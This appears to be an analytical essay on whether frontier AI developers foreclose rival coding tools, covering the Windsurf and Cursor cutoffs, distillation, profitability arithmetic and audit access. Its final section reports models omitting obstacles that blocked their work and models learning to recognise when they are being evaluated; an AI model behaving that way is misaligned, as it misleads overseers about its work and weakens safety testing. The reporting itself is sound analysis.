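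How much the episode hurt Windsurf is unclear. Akshat Agarwal, a vice-president there, said in TechTalks' *Windsurf navigates AI’s model-application war with Devin, renewed Anthropic pact* (2025) that users had asked for direct access more than anything else, but that usage had not dropped significantly. Ramzanali and Rajan cite press reports of frustrated users, some of whom left for competitors. SiliconANGLE put Windsurf's annualised sales at $82 million in July, down from the $100 million reported in April. The two figures may not measure the same thing, and two months of doubt about who would own the company could also have driven customers away.

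### xAI's use of Claude, January 2026

In January 2026, Anthropic limited xAI's use of Claude through Cursor, according to press reports that Ramzanali and Rajan cite. xAI is Elon Musk's AI company and develops the Grok models. Cursor, then the largest independent coding tool, remained an Anthropic customer. The same reports describe a crackdown on unauthorised use of Claude by third-party harnesses, which are programs that connect a model to a user's files and tools.

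Ramzanali and Rajan call the xAI measure an abuse of Anthropic's position as a gatekeeper. Unlike Windsurf, which sold a coding tool, xAI was using one. It lost at least some of its use of Claude in Cursor, but Cursor could still sell Claude to everyone else. The possible harm to competition was upstream, because xAI was building a competing model and its programmers now had less access to Claude. The measure also showed that a developer can cut off a named competitor without cutting off the product that competitor uses to get access.

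### Cursor, August to December 2026

Cursor soon became much closer to xAI. SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, absorbed xAI in February 2026. In April, SpaceX obtained the right either to buy Cursor for $60 billion later in the year or to pay $10 billion for the two companies' joint work (Bloomberg, *SpaceX Has Deal for Right to Acquire Cursor for $60 Billion*, 2026). It announced in June that it would buy Cursor. When OpenAI decided to stop supplying models to Cursor, Cursor was already offering Grok 4.5, which it had built with SpaceX's AI business in July (Constantin, *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition*, 2026). The purchase closed on 14 August.

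Two weeks later, on 28 August, OpenAI notified SpaceX that it intended to stop supplying models to Cursor on 12 November. It explained the decision the same day in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX*. The 76 days' notice was the longest the contract allowed. Cursor would keep access to existing models until 12 November, but OpenAI would not supply new ones, including the forthcoming Astra.

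OpenAI wrote that it "cannot be confident" SpaceX would follow its terms of service, citing two earlier breaches. Twitter, which SpaceX now owns, broke its contract with OpenAI after Musk bought the company. xAI committed the other breach, which Musk had admitted under oath earlier in 2026. OpenAI normally relies on custom contracts with large partners to enforce its terms and ensure that products use its models safely at scale. It could cancel its contract with Cursor only within a limited time after a change of control, so it could not wait long to see how SpaceX behaved. OpenAI added that more capable models gave it more responsibility for how customers used them.

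OpenAI praised Cursor's team and product and did not blame the company. Techzine's *OpenAI withdraws models from Cursor following acquisition by SpaceX* describes the withdrawal as a precaution directed at SpaceX, the new owner.

Musk responded that he "couldn't care less" (Shah and Kalia, *OpenAI to cut off AI models for SpaceX-owned Cursor*). Michael Truell, a Cursor co-founder who had become a SpaceX executive, was more conciliatory and said he was talking to OpenAI. Crowdfund Insider's *OpenAI Terminates Cursor Collab Following SpaceX Acquisition* paraphrases him as saying that Cursor had treated OpenAI's platform as neutral infrastructure for years. Within hours of OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic co-founder Tom Brown said his company would add computing capacity for Claude in Cursor.

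On 12 November OpenAI extended the deadline. On 2 December it announced a new agreement with SpaceX, which had just renamed Cursor to Grok Build. *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX's Grok Build* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the agreement includes stronger protections around the use of OpenAI's models and their outputs. OpenAI credited "important technical progress" by the two teams but did not explain in its post what that progress was. *OpenAI Reverses Plan To Cut SpaceX-Owned Grok Build Access To Its Models* (Reuters, 2026) confirms that the tool will offer the GPT-6 family of models.

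OpenAI never carried out its threat of a total refusal, but it did refuse to supply new models from the day of the notice. It described the December agreement as bringing Astra to the tool, which suggests that Cursor could not sell Astra directly until then. If this harmed competition at all, economists would call it partial foreclosure by delay.

### Distillation as a reason to refuse

The breach Musk admitted to was distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of another. A company sends a strong model many requests, stores the answers, and trains its own model to produce similar ones. The company's model can gain some of the stronger model's ability even though the company never sees the stronger model's weights or training data. The company avoids much of the work of finding out what good answers look like, which the stronger model's developer has already paid for.

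OpenAI's terms forbid customers to distil its models into competing ones, and OpenAI describes xAI's terms as similar. Anthropic's terms also restrict the practice. A company that distils a model against such terms breaches its contract, but the developer has to detect this first. A large volume of varied programming requests could come from distillation or from normal use of a popular coding tool.

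A coding tool is an unusually good place to collect such material. IDC's *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) notes that Cursor produces a large, concentrated stream of OpenAI outputs on writing code, finding errors, reviewing changes and using other software. These outputs would be valuable for training Grok, which now had the same owner as Cursor. IDC also notes that nobody had accused Cursor itself of misusing OpenAI's models. OpenAI acted on what the new owner's companies had done elsewhere and what Cursor's position would now make possible.

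This makes distillation a better reason than a general dislike of helping competitors, because it could cause the supplier a loss beyond ordinary competition. A tool that sells good access to Astra takes customers from OpenAI's coding product, Codex, but pays for every request. If the tool's developer also uses the answers to train a model, OpenAI may lose customers for its own models too, a loss the price per request was never meant to cover.

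The same reasoning overlaps with Carlton and Waldman's theory, in which a monopolist refuses to supply a rival today to keep it out of the monopolist's main market later. A ban on distillation has that effect on a customer that wants to become a model supplier, but it also protects the developer's incentive to invest in models that others could otherwise copy cheaply. Carlton and Waldman's explanation needs evidence that the rival was moving upstream, as SpaceX plainly was, but the same evidence also supports the developer's defence.

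Even after the cut-off, developers could have used OpenAI's models in Cursor with their own keys at standard prices, an option that only partly fits the distillation reason. IDC argues that this would have helped OpenAI enforce its terms by giving it a direct contract with each customer and letting it trace their requests. But the answers would still have reached users through software that SpaceX controlled. OpenAI may have judged that the smaller volume made the risk acceptable, or that it could forbid SpaceX to keep the answers. If it was confident in such a ban, it is less clear why the same ban could not have worked under the old contract.

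### How to recognise a pretext

Outsiders cannot observe a developer's motives, but they can check whether a refusal is consistent with the stated reason. The motives may be mixed, since a developer may sincerely worry about a customer and also benefit commercially from cutting it off.

One way to test a stated reason is to compare how the developer treats the rival with how it treats everyone else to whom the reason should apply. A chip shortage affects all customers, and it affects the developer's own products if they run on the same chips. The developer may reasonably favour customers with long contracts or those who paid in advance, but if only its competitors lose capacity, the shortage does not explain the choice. If the reason is distillation, the comparison should be with other customers that train models, especially any that have broken the developer's terms before. A hospital that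 uses a model to summarise records is unlikely to train a competing one, so a developer can fairly treat it differently from SpaceX. The developer's own product is not a useful comparison here, because a developer is entitled to train on its own model's outputs.

A reason also deserves more suspicion if nobody mentioned it until the customer became a rival. A concern older than the takeover or product launch that made the customer a threat will usually have left traces, such as earlier warnings, contract clauses or action against other customers. A new reason can still be true, because a change of owner can create a real risk on the day it happens. In that case, earlier evidence about the new owner would help to show whether the risk is real.

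The developer could also have capped the number of requests, raised the price, held back only the most capable model, blocked named users, or required the customer to agree not to store outputs and to let an auditor check. If one of these would have dealt with the danger without an unreasonable burden, a complete refusal is harder to justify. It is fair to make some allowance for hindsight, since a safeguard that exists in December may not have existed in August.

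Finally, the length of notice before a cutoff should match the danger. A developer that finds a customer running an attack can reasonably close the account within minutes. Distrust of a customer's new owner or a foreseeable shortage rarely requires that speed. A customer that sells the model to others needs time to find a replacement and warn its own users. Long notice can also count against a developer that calls a customer dangerous but keeps supplying it for months.

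No single comparison settles a case. If a refusal does badly on all four, it is hard to explain by the stated reason. Even a refusal that does well on all four could have been profitable and might harm competition.

### Windsurf: capacity or ownership

Anthropic's two reasons are most convincing together. A shortage of computing power would have forced it to cut some customer's access, and Windsurf was a sensible choice because, given the reports that a competitor would take it over, its business would probably not last. Kaplan's reference to customers "sustainably" working with Anthropic fits this reading. The shortage may have been severe, as Anthropic was still waiting for new capacity from Amazon.

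Limited capacity explains much less of Anthropic's decision to cut off Windsurf without the takeover. Windsurf was offering to pay for everything it used, and Anthropic had enough capacity to supply Claude 4 directly to three of Windsurf's competitors and to keep selling Claude Code. Anthropic also let Windsurf's users reach Claude with their own keys, so at least some of the same requests still reached its servers, though higher prices would have reduced the number.

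Ownership also explains the timing of Windsurf's renewed direct access better than a chip shortage does. Anthropic resumed supply within days of Cognition's purchase of Windsurf, as soon as it was clear that OpenAI would not own the company. If chips had been the main obstacle, more would have had to arrive that same week. This is possible, and Anthropic may also have been able to serve Windsurf from capacity already set aside for Cognition, an existing customer. The two decisions are not exact opposites, because Anthropic restored access to Claude Sonnet 4, not to the older models it had cut in June.

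Kaplan gave the ownership reason openly, so "pretext" would be a harsh word for it, but the reason was commercial and not about safety or security. The Decoder suggests that Anthropic may have wanted to keep Claude's outputs away from OpenAI, which would resemble OpenAI's later worry about SpaceX. In his published remarks, Kaplan discussed partnerships, competitors and computing power, and did not accuse OpenAI or Windsurf of misusing anything.

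A connection to OpenAI was evidently not enough for a product to lose access to Anthropic's models. Anthropic supplied Claude 4 directly to GitHub Copilot, whose owner, Microsoft, had invested billions in OpenAI. It also supplied Cursor, whose maker had received its first investment, of $8 million, in a round led by OpenAI's start-up fund. A defender of Anthropic could argue that full ownership is different, because an owner can direct the product and see its data, while a small investor usually can't.

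The short notice is the weakest part of Anthropic's case. Anthropic gave Windsurf less than a week, even though OpenAI had not announced a purchase, let alone completed one. It could have prepared to end supply on the day the deal closed, or offered a smaller volume for a few months. The record shows no emergency that would explain why it did neither. A very acute shortage could explain it, but only Anthropic's internal records would show whether one existed.

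Anthropic made the opposite choice about Cursor a year later. It promised Cursor more capacity even though SpaceX owned a competing model developer, just as OpenAI was a competitor when it tried to buy Windsurf. IDC suggests that Anthropic wanted to protect its broader relationship with SpaceX, including its access to SpaceX's computing resources. That would be a capacity reason too, since Anthropic might have lost access to chips by cutting off Cursor. Anthropic therefore had no fixed rule against selling Claude to products that competitors own, and its willingness to sell seems to have depended on what else it was getting from the owner.

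### Cursor: distrust or rivalry

OpenAI has better evidence that its worry came before the purchase. It cited an April 2023 New York Times article as evidence of Twitter's breach. By the end of April 2026, months before SpaceX took control of Cursor, Musk had also testified that xAI had trained on OpenAI's outputs.

OpenAI's conduct between April and August is harder to interpret. SpaceX announced in April that it was already working closely with Cursor on AI for programming, and Cursor had released Grok 4.5 before OpenAI gave notice. If the danger was SpaceX's access to outputs, part of that danger may have existed for months while OpenAI continued to supply Cursor. An innocent explanation is that the contractual right OpenAI used to cancel arose only when Cursor changed hands. It is not publicly known whether OpenAI asked for extra safeguards in the meantime.

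There is also no good comparison to show whether OpenAI treated SpaceX like other customers. That would take another large customer that trains its own models and whose owner has admitted to breaking OpenAI's terms, but with whom OpenAI had no quarrel. Musk had sued OpenAI for $150 billion and lost in May, when a jury found that he had filed too late. Personal hostility could therefore have contributed to the decision, even if OpenAI had no security worry and no plan to weaken a competitor.

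OpenAI handled notice far better than Anthropic. It gave the longest period its contract allowed, kept current models running and promised to help developers through the change. OpenAI's claim was more limited than one of immediate danger, which would have fit poorly with such long notice. It withheld Astra, where it thought misuse would matter most, and accepted the risk with models that Cursor already had.

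The December agreement shows that a milder solution was possible by then. OpenAI's supporters can say that a supplier with a sincere objection should return once it has the protections it asked for, as OpenAI did, and that a developer determined to remove a competitor would not have given it Astra. Critics can reply that the two companies might have agreed on the same protections in August without a public threat, and that Cursor went more than three months without new OpenAI models while they negotiated. IDC had expected the withdrawal to help Codex, because developers would have lost a leading alternative for using OpenAI's models. OpenAI may also have changed course because the threat was not working. Anthropic had offered Cursor more capacity, and Musk at least appeared not to mind.

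The terms of the new agreement would help decide between these readings. If SpaceX accepted a ban on storing outputs, or technical controls that prevent their use in training Grok, OpenAI got a remedy for the problem it described in August. If the main changes concerned prices, volumes or which customers Cursor could serve, the complaint about distillation would look more like a bargaining position.

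## Whether a model developer can foreclose rival deployers, and gain by it

When OpenAI announced that it would stop supplying Cursor, the tool's co-founder Michael Truell said that OpenAI's models carried only about 5% of Cursor's user traffic. If so, Cursor could lose every OpenAI model and keep most of its business. A developer's power over a deployer therefore depends on what else the deployer can use. How much the developer gains by refusing supply depends on where the deployer's users go.

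### What a deployer can use instead

Cursor also offered Claude, Gemini and Grok models, so it had working substitutes on the day of the announcement. The 5% figure suggests that its users already did most of their work without OpenAI, but it does not show that losing OpenAI's models would do Cursor little harm. Truell had good reason to reassure customers, and many people on social media didn't believe him. "Traffic" could also mean people, requests or computing work.

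A model that handles a small share of requests can matter to many customers. Some programmers turn to a second model only when their usual one fails. If 30% of Cursor's subscribers sent a sixth of their requests to OpenAI for this reason, those requests would make up 5% of Cursor's total. If a quarter of these subscribers left after losing their fallback, Cursor would lose 7.5% of its subscribers.

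The figure also predates Astra, the model OpenAI was about to withhold, and it covers only one supplier. Unless most of the other 95% ran on models that Cursor or its owner controlled, some other developer carried far more traffic and could have done far more damage by refusing to supply Cursor. That developer was most likely Anthropic, since Menlo estimates its share of enterprise spending on model APIs at 55%.

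Large coding tools usually offer many models. In late 2025 Windsurf listed more than 20, from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba, according to Ramzanali and Rajan. A deployer that already offers many models has done most of the work needed to switch, but one that built its product around a single model has to change much more than a line of code. Its standing instructions contain many small corrections for that model's quirks. Its software is written for the way that model requests files and runs commands, and a new model will make different mistakes when doing this. The deployer also has to rerun its tests and write new ones, because tests designed around the old model's failures may miss the new one's.

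Even when no contract ties a deployer to a model, its staff know that model's strengths and failures and would have to learn another's. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Economics of AI Foundation Models*, call this learning-based lock-in. Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market concentration implications of foundation models*, doubted that businesses built on one company's API could switch easily if its prices rose.

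Open-weight models are a deployer's safest fallback, though the best of them now trail the best closed models by some months. Vipra and Korinek expected this kind of market, with a few companies at the frontier and intense competition behind them. A coding tool can send routine requests to an open model and use closed models only for hard problems. It then buys less from frontier developers, but the hard problems may be the reason customers pay for the tool.

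Cloud resale and users' own API keys can reduce the harm when a developer refuses to supply a deployer, though resale did not give Windsurf enough capacity in 2025. Pipeline Mag's *OpenAI Cutting Off Cursor Shows Who Really Owns Your Coding Tool* (2026), an AI-generated article, cites Cursor's documentation to explain that a user's own key would have restored OpenAI's models in Cursor's chat, while code completion would have continued to run on Cursor's built-in models. Users with their own keys pay both the deployer and the developer, and the deployer loses whatever it earned by reselling the model. The developer keeps its margin on those users' requests, so it loses less by refusing.

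### How long a lead has to last

Ramzanali and Rajan argue that frequent changes of leader among model developers could produce a "serial monopoly", in which each leader has a monopolist's advantages for a few months after a major release. They are replying to observers who think the leading developer cannot exploit its position because a competitor may overtake it at any moment. They also argue that small leads compound in a fast-moving field, and that the lead might stop changing hands if models became better than people at improving models.

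The two best-documented refusals provide some evidence on how much a few months without access matter. A Windsurf executive said the tool's usage did not drop significantly during almost two months without direct access to Claude 4. Neither OpenAI nor Cursor has published figures on how many customers Cursor lost while it waited for Astra. Both tools had other frontier models to offer throughout. A serial monopoly would be more dangerous for a deployer if its users all wanted the new model for the same task, or if each new leader refused the same rivals.

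Menlo's estimates partly support both sides. OpenAI lost its lead in API spending to Anthropic, so leadership does change. But Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have together taken share from everyone else. Customers who leave one of the three seem mostly to go to another, so being able to switch protects a deployer only as long as at least one of them will supply it.

A developer could also keep its best model for internal use. If competing suppliers did the same, their best models would be unavailable to rival deployers too. Developers have already limited access in milder ways. Anthropic restricted its release of Mythos, and OpenAI gave a few chosen partners early access to GPT-4 before releasing it in 2023. Vipra and Korinek report that OpenAI's choice of partners led to accusations of cronyism. One partner was the payments company Stripe, in which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was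 an early investor.

Rival deployers would suffer most if the developer used the withheld model in its own products, which would foreclose all of them at once without singling any out. If the developer used the model only for research, rivals would face no direct disadvantage at first, but the developer's later models and products might improve faster than anyone else's. A developer that withholds a model because it is dangerous can make that reason more believable by also keeping the model out of its own products.

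### Where a coding tool's users go

A developer profits from refusing to supply a rival when the diversion ratio exceeds u/(u + d), where u is the monthly margin on the model and d is the extra margin on the developer's own product. With u = $8 and d = $12, the threshold is 40%.

A coding tool's users have more choices than staying or moving to the developer. The table uses invented numbers to show what happens to 100 customers who had been using the refused model in a rival's tool. One column covers an ordinary month, when other models are about as good, and the other covers the weeks after a release that puts the developer clearly ahead.

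| What customers do after the refusal | Change in the developer's profit, each | Ordinary month | After a major release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay and use another developer's model | −$8 | 50 | 20 |
| Stay and bring their own key | $0 | 20 | 20 |
| Move to another independent tool that sells the same model | $0 | 10 | 15 |
| Move to the developer's own product | +$12 | 20 | 45 |
| **Total change** | | **−$160** | **+$380** |

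With these margins, the developer gains if more than two customers move to its product for every three who stay with the rival and use another model. Whether refusal is profitable can change from month to month, so a developer might prefer to delay a rival's access to its newest model rather than cut the rival off permanently. It would withhold the model while it had a lead and start selling it to the rival once competitors had caught up.

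No public source gives the diversion ratio for any coding tool, but spending figures allow a rough guess. Menlo estimates that about 71% of what businesses spend on coding tools goes to model developers' own agents. If customers who left a rival split the same way, a developer with half of those agents' sales would gain about 35% of them, just below the threshold. The figure falls further because many customers would never leave the rival.

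Cable companies that withheld sports channels from rivals could win customers only in the areas they served. Anthropic and OpenAI don't have that limit, because a programmer almost anywhere can sign up for Claude Code or Codex. If either company withheld its models from a rival, the share of the rival's customers who switched to its own product would depend mainly on how good the rival's remaining models were.

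The margins are uncertain too. In 2023, Vipra and Korinek could not tell whether OpenAI's API prices covered its costs, and they described free chatbots as a clear case of selling below cost to win users. If a developer also loses money on each user of its coding product, d is negative and refusal cannot be profitable at today's prices. It would be giving up revenue now in the hope of raising prices or cutting costs later, so it would need to expect the new users to stay.

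### When the chips run out

All of this assumes the developer has spare computing capacity. If its servers are full and other buyers are waiting, willing to pay the same price as the rival, the developer can sell them whatever it withholds from the rival at the same $8 margin.

At a diversion ratio of 25%, a developer with spare capacity loses $3 per customer by refusing to supply a rival. A developer with full servers gains $3 instead, because it can resell the freed capacity. A quarter of that capacity serves customers who have moved to the developer's own product, where it earns $8 + $12 = $20, and the rest serves new buyers, from whom it earns $8. The average is 0.25 × $20 + 0.75 × $8 = $11, compared with $8 before. The $3 gain equals the diversion ratio times the downstream margin, or 25% of $12.

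Refusal is now profitable at any level of diversion, as long as the waiting buyers pay as much as the rival did. The gain is smaller if people use the model more heavily in the developer's own product. If each person needs 50% more capacity there, that capacity would have earned $12 elsewhere, and the gain falls from $3 to $2 (25% of $8).

A shortage also gives the developer a truthful reason to refuse somebody, since it can prove from its own records that it has more orders than it can fill. Those records don't explain why it refused a rival rather than another customer. The developer gains $3 per customer from diversion if it cuts off a rival coding tool, but nothing if it cuts off a hospital software company that competes with none of its products. Scarcity therefore makes foreclosure more likely and the capacity excuse more plausible.

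A developer could instead deal with a shortage by raising its price for everyone or by cutting every customer's allowance by the same percentage. Either would leave rivals in the same position as other buyers.

Something similar has happened one level up, where cloud companies allocate chips to model developers and startups. Ramzanali and Rajan cite a January 2025 report by the US Federal Trade Commission, which found that a large cloud company had given a startup lower priority for leading chips in order to serve its partner, a big model developer. This is good evidence that suppliers under pressure favour companies they have ties to, but weaker evidence of foreclosure, because Ramzanali and Rajan do not say whether the startup competed with the partner or lost customers.

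Suppliers can also use a shortage to increase competition among their buyers. Vipra and Korinek describe how Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, gave newer cloud companies such as CoreWeave preferential access to its chips, which made the cloud market more competitive. A supplier that fears depending on a few large buyers may want to keep smaller ones in business, and a model developer could have the same reason to support independent coding tools.

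### Trust, data and other costs of refusing

The formula counts only the rival's customers, but cutting off a rival can also affect what the developer's other customers do. After Anthropic cut off Windsurf, the reporter Maxwell Zeff told Anthropic's chief science officer that many startups had concluded they might not compete with Anthropic now but might later. A startup worried about this can send part of its work to another developer as insurance against being cut off.

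A refusal can easily cost the developer more than it brings in, because other API customers may stop trusting it and leave. Suppose a refusal gains $3 a month on each of a rival's 100,000 customers, or $300,000. If the developer earns $10 million a month from all its other API customers, it loses that gain once 3% of that business leaves. Distrust does less damage while the developer's servers are full, because other buyers replace the customers who leave.

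Anthropic's share of API spending kept growing after the Windsurf episode, so there is little sign that distrust hurt it. The share might have grown more without that distrust, and a startup that adds a second supplier may still spend most of its budget with the first. But a loss too small to show in these figures is unlikely to deter a developer that expects a large gain from cutting off a rival.

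A developer that refuses access also loses information about how people use its model in the rival's product. Xu and colleagues give reasons to think this loss is modest. Under their contracts, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google can't use much of the data from business and API customers to train base models, and raw usage logs are rarely good enough for that training. The developer may even gain data, because it can see more of what customers do in its own product, including which suggestions they accept.

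A deployer that is refused access may build its own model and compete with the developer. The refusal takes away revenue that could have paid for that model, as in Carlton and Waldman's theory, but also gives the deployer a stronger reason to build it.

### Holding back knowledge instead of access

A developer can also weaken future competitors by revealing less about its model. Xu and colleagues studied this choice in a two-period game. In the first period, one developer, the incumbent, is the only supplier. It sets a high or low licence fee and decides how much to reveal about how its model works. A deployer then chooses how much effort to put into adapting the model, which determines the quality of its product. In the second period, another developer enters, and the deployer chooses between the two developers.

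Openness makes adaptation cheaper, so the deployer does more of it, attracts more users and pays the incumbent more in fees. But the entrant learns from that openness too, which makes its own model cheaper to adapt. The deployer's experience works in the incumbent's favour, because a team that knows the first model can continue to adapt it at lower cost. Both developers charge the low fee and are fully open in the second period, so the deployer stays with the incumbent if

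k × Q ≥ η,

where Q is the quality of its product in the first period, η is the incumbent's openness in that period, and k measures how strongly experience lowers later costs. Xu and colleagues call this last effect the data flywheel.

The incumbent's best choice depends on k. The table applies the paper's formulas to the values used for most of its figures, with fees of 0.5 or 2.5 and openness of at most 1.5.

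| k | First-period fee | First-period openness | Product quality, first period | Product quality, second period | Second-period supplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2.5 | 1.50 | 3.1 | 14.1 | Entrant |
| 0.20 | 2.5 | 0.33 | 1.7 | 7.5 | Incumbent |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 1.29 | 5.1 | 12.9 | Incumbent |

When k is low, the incumbent expects to lose the deployer anyway, so it is fully open and charges as much as it can while it has no rival. Xu and colleagues call this "Harvest". When k is in the middle range, the incumbent "Defends" by cutting openness just enough to keep the deployer. This raises its total profit only slightly, from 7.8 to 7.9, but nearly halves the quality of the deployer's product in both periods. When k is high, the incumbent can "Dominate" by charging little and revealing a lot, because the deployer's experience will tie it to the incumbent's model.

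Xu and colleagues then let the incumbent and the deployer merge, and assume the merged firm shuts the entrant out. If the incumbent would have kept the deployer anyway, the merger improves the product, because the licence fee disappears and the incumbent no longer has a reason to hide anything. If the entrant would have won, the merger lowers quality in the second period.

They also warn of an "openness trap", in which a law requiring full openness can lead a strong incumbent to give up on the second period and charge the high fee in the first, which may leave society worse off. With the values in the table, this happens only when k is very close to the maximum the game allows, about 0.267. At k = 0.25, compulsory openness would still raise total welfare.

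The game has limited bearing on Cursor or Windsurf. The firm at risk of foreclosure is the entering developer, and the only deployer is the customer both developers compete for. Before the merger, the incumbent has no product that competes with the deployer's. Xu and colleagues also assume that the two models are equally capable, that the deployer does not plan ahead, and that the entrant only learns from the incumbent and never invents anything. Still, the game suggests another way that refusing access could hurt a developer. A deployer's experience with a model is valuable to the model's supplier, and a deployer that is cut off has to build up that experience with a competitor.

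### Does it matter that nobody is exclusive?

In *A “Minority Report” on Antitrust Policy in the Generative AI Ecosystem*, the law professor Barnett (2026) argues that foreclosure is unlikely because AI companies rarely tie themselves to a single partner. He accepts the modern theory of foreclosure, including that an integrated firm can shut out rivals at least as efficient as itself, but doubts that the facts fit it.

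Barnett's main example is Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI. At first, OpenAI had to use Microsoft's cloud. In January 2025 that requirement was replaced by Microsoft's right to make the first offer of capacity, which Microsoft gave up in October 2025. By then OpenAI had signed cloud deals with Oracle, Google and CoreWeave. It had also licensed its chatbot to Apple and reportedly undercut Microsoft's prices for business customers. Barnett concludes that if Microsoft had wanted to keep OpenAI's models from its competitors, it had plainly failed.

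He also thinks these partnerships helped competition. Without Microsoft's roughly $13 billion, OpenAI might never have challenged Google. Open models add pressure on the leaders, and he compares them to Google's free Android system, which overtook Nokia's phone software within a few years. He calls his analysis tentative, and it covers events only through the end of 2025.

Other sceptics reach similar conclusions. Truth on the Market's *The Great AI Monopoly That Wasn’t* argues that lasting market power and proven harm "remain elusive" after years of investigation. Schrepel and Pentland (2025), in *Competition between AI foundation models*, describe competition among models as strong and dynamic, though they want the law to prevent a few companies from halting it.

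Barnett's argument is about cloud companies and model developers, one level above the relationship between developers and deployers. Part of it still applies, because a deployer that buys from several developers, as Cursor does, is much harder to foreclose. But a non-exclusive contract lets the deployer buy elsewhere without obliging any developer to sell to it. Windsurf had several suppliers and still lost direct access to the models its users asked for most.

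Ownership also matters more at this level. Barnett stresses that Microsoft held only a minority stake in OpenAI and had no votes, and under the formula a smaller stake does weaken the incentive to refuse rivals. An investor with a 10% stake in a downstream product counts only $1.20 of the $12 margin, so its threshold is 8/9.2, or 87%, compared with 40% for a full owner. Ramzanali and Rajan worry that OpenAI's start-up fund has a reason to favour Harvey, a legal AI company it has invested in, over other legal startups. The higher threshold makes this less pressing when capacity is plentiful. When servers are full, however, even the 10% investor gains 25% of $1.20, or 30 cents, for each customer of a refused competitor. Anthropic owns all of Claude Code and OpenAI owns all of Codex, so each counts the full margin on its own product.

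Stucke and Ezrachi make the opposing case in *Antitrust & AI supply chains*. They picture a competitive market as one with several rivals at every layer, from chips to applications, and no company active in more than one layer. The AI industry looks very different. They worry that companies with power in one layer will extend it into the next, helped by the data, scale and networks of users that entrenched today's large technology platforms. They think authorities noticed that entrenchment too late, and that keeping a market open is far easier than reopening it.

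Vipra and Korinek raised the same concern about applications built on models. In 2023 they noted that Altman had promised OpenAI would not compete with its customers. Ramzanali and Wheeler (2026), in *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners*, describe a market in which the leading developers compete with their customers by building, buying and investing in applications.

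The critics are right that the market structure needed for foreclosure now exists in coding, where the main suppliers sell competing products and have refused to supply rivals. Barnett and the other sceptics are also right that this structure alone proves little. No one has yet shown that a refusal raised prices for programmers, reduced their choice for long or drove a capable tool out of business. Stucke and Ezrachi's argument about timing means that authorities may have to act before such proof exists, but the same argument would justify intervention in almost any young market with large firms.

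### Which conditions hold in late 2026

Foreclosure is most likely when a developer's model is clearly better for the task and the deployer has no other model ready. Few large coding tools are in this position, because they can choose from three frontier suppliers and open models, but a major release can put them in it for some weeks. Small companies that have built everything around one model are always exposed, though a developer has little to gain from refusing a rival with few customers.

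The developer also needs a product that the rival's customers will accept as a replacement. Developers plainly have one in coding. In most other fields they have no comparable specialised product, so refusing a deployer access would mainly send its users to another supplier's model.

A developer has a much stronger incentive to refuse rivals access when its servers are full. Anthropic described a capacity shortage in 2025 but promised Cursor more capacity in August 2026, so this incentive may vary from month to month and between developers. Concern for its reputation might restrain a developer, but Anthropic has grown since it restricted Windsurf's access, which suggests that customers will tolerate at least one refusal.

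Any single developer today would therefore probably lose money by permanently refusing to supply a large tool that offers many models. But it could well profit from delaying its closest rival's access to its newest model during a shortage and while its lead lasts. A delay would also be harder to detect than a refusal, because developers often have ordinary reasons to release a model to some customers before others.

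## Denying a rival deployer the access it needs for a safety audit

A developer that delays a rival's access to a new model gains a lead of a few weeks. It could gain a longer advantage by supplying the model on time but withholding the access the rival needs to test its safety. Most of the rival's users would notice nothing, but a hospital or bank that requires safety evidence before buying would have to choose another supplier, perhaps the developer itself.

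### What the developer's own tests leave out

Frontier developers test their models at length before release. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety report, covers jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around safety training), instructions hidden in material the model reads, health questions, invented facts and several kinds of deception. A deployer has little reason to repeat all of these tests, but its product adds standing instructions, connections to files and software, sometimes fine-tuning, and a particular group of users. Any of these can cause failures that the developer never saw. For example, a model that answers general medical questions well may do worse when a clinic's software gives it only half of a patient's record.

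Codex, OpenAI's own coding product, shows how much these additions matter. In two of OpenAI's tests, GPT-6.2 Astra and the more efficient GPT-6.2 Sol failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file, more often than the earlier Astra did. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, instructions added in Codex substantially reduce these omissions. A rival that buys the same model for its own coding tool gets the fault but not those instructions. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) discloses the problem on a separate page, so a rival can write its own instructions, but it still has to test whether they work in its product.

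The Astra report also includes a forecast of misbehaviour, which OpenAI made by simulating deployment on its internal Codex traffic. This is a sensible way to predict what will go wrong in Codex, but the forecast is weaker evidence about a competing tool with different instructions and permissions, and weaker still about software for hospitals.

Miriam Vogel, who heads EqualAI, points out in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) that most people use AI through deployers such as banks, social media platforms and news organisations. Lawrence Chan, a former researcher at the evaluator METR, says in the same article that models are learning to recognise when someone is evaluating them. A deployer has an advantage because, with its users' permission, it can build tests from real conversations, which should be harder for a model to tell apart from ordinary use.

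### What an audit takes

A developer could withhold any of the following without closing the rival's account.

| What the deployer needs | Why | How a developer could withhold it |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed version of the model | The results have to apply to the model that users get | Sell only the latest version, or retire old ones quickly |
| Enough queries | Rare failures appear only in many trials | Set low usage limits, or charge the full price for every test |
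| Permission to attack the system | Hostile users will attack it too | Forbid attacks in the terms, or let automatic filters suspend the account |
| Reasoning traces or output probabilities | They help to explain a failure or estimate how common it is | Return only the final text |
| Documentation | The deployer must know what the developer tested and found | Publish headline scores and reserve the full results for its own product team |
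| Notice of changes | The deployer must know when to test again | Adjust the model or its safety filters without telling customers |

Many of these restrictions have ordinary explanations. Developers forbid attacks because most attackers are not auditors, and they limit requests because their server capacity is limited. A rival would struggle to prove that such a term targeted it, especially if every customer had the same contract and only the developer's own product team was exempt.

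Usage limits can seriously hinder a safety audit. If an auditor runs 3,000 independent conversations and sees no failure, it can be about 95% confident that the true failure rate is below one in 1,000. A deployer that wants this assurance for ten kinds of task needs 30,000 conversations. Under a limit of 1,000 a day, the audit takes a month, and if the developer updates the model every month, the results will be out of date by the time the audit ends.

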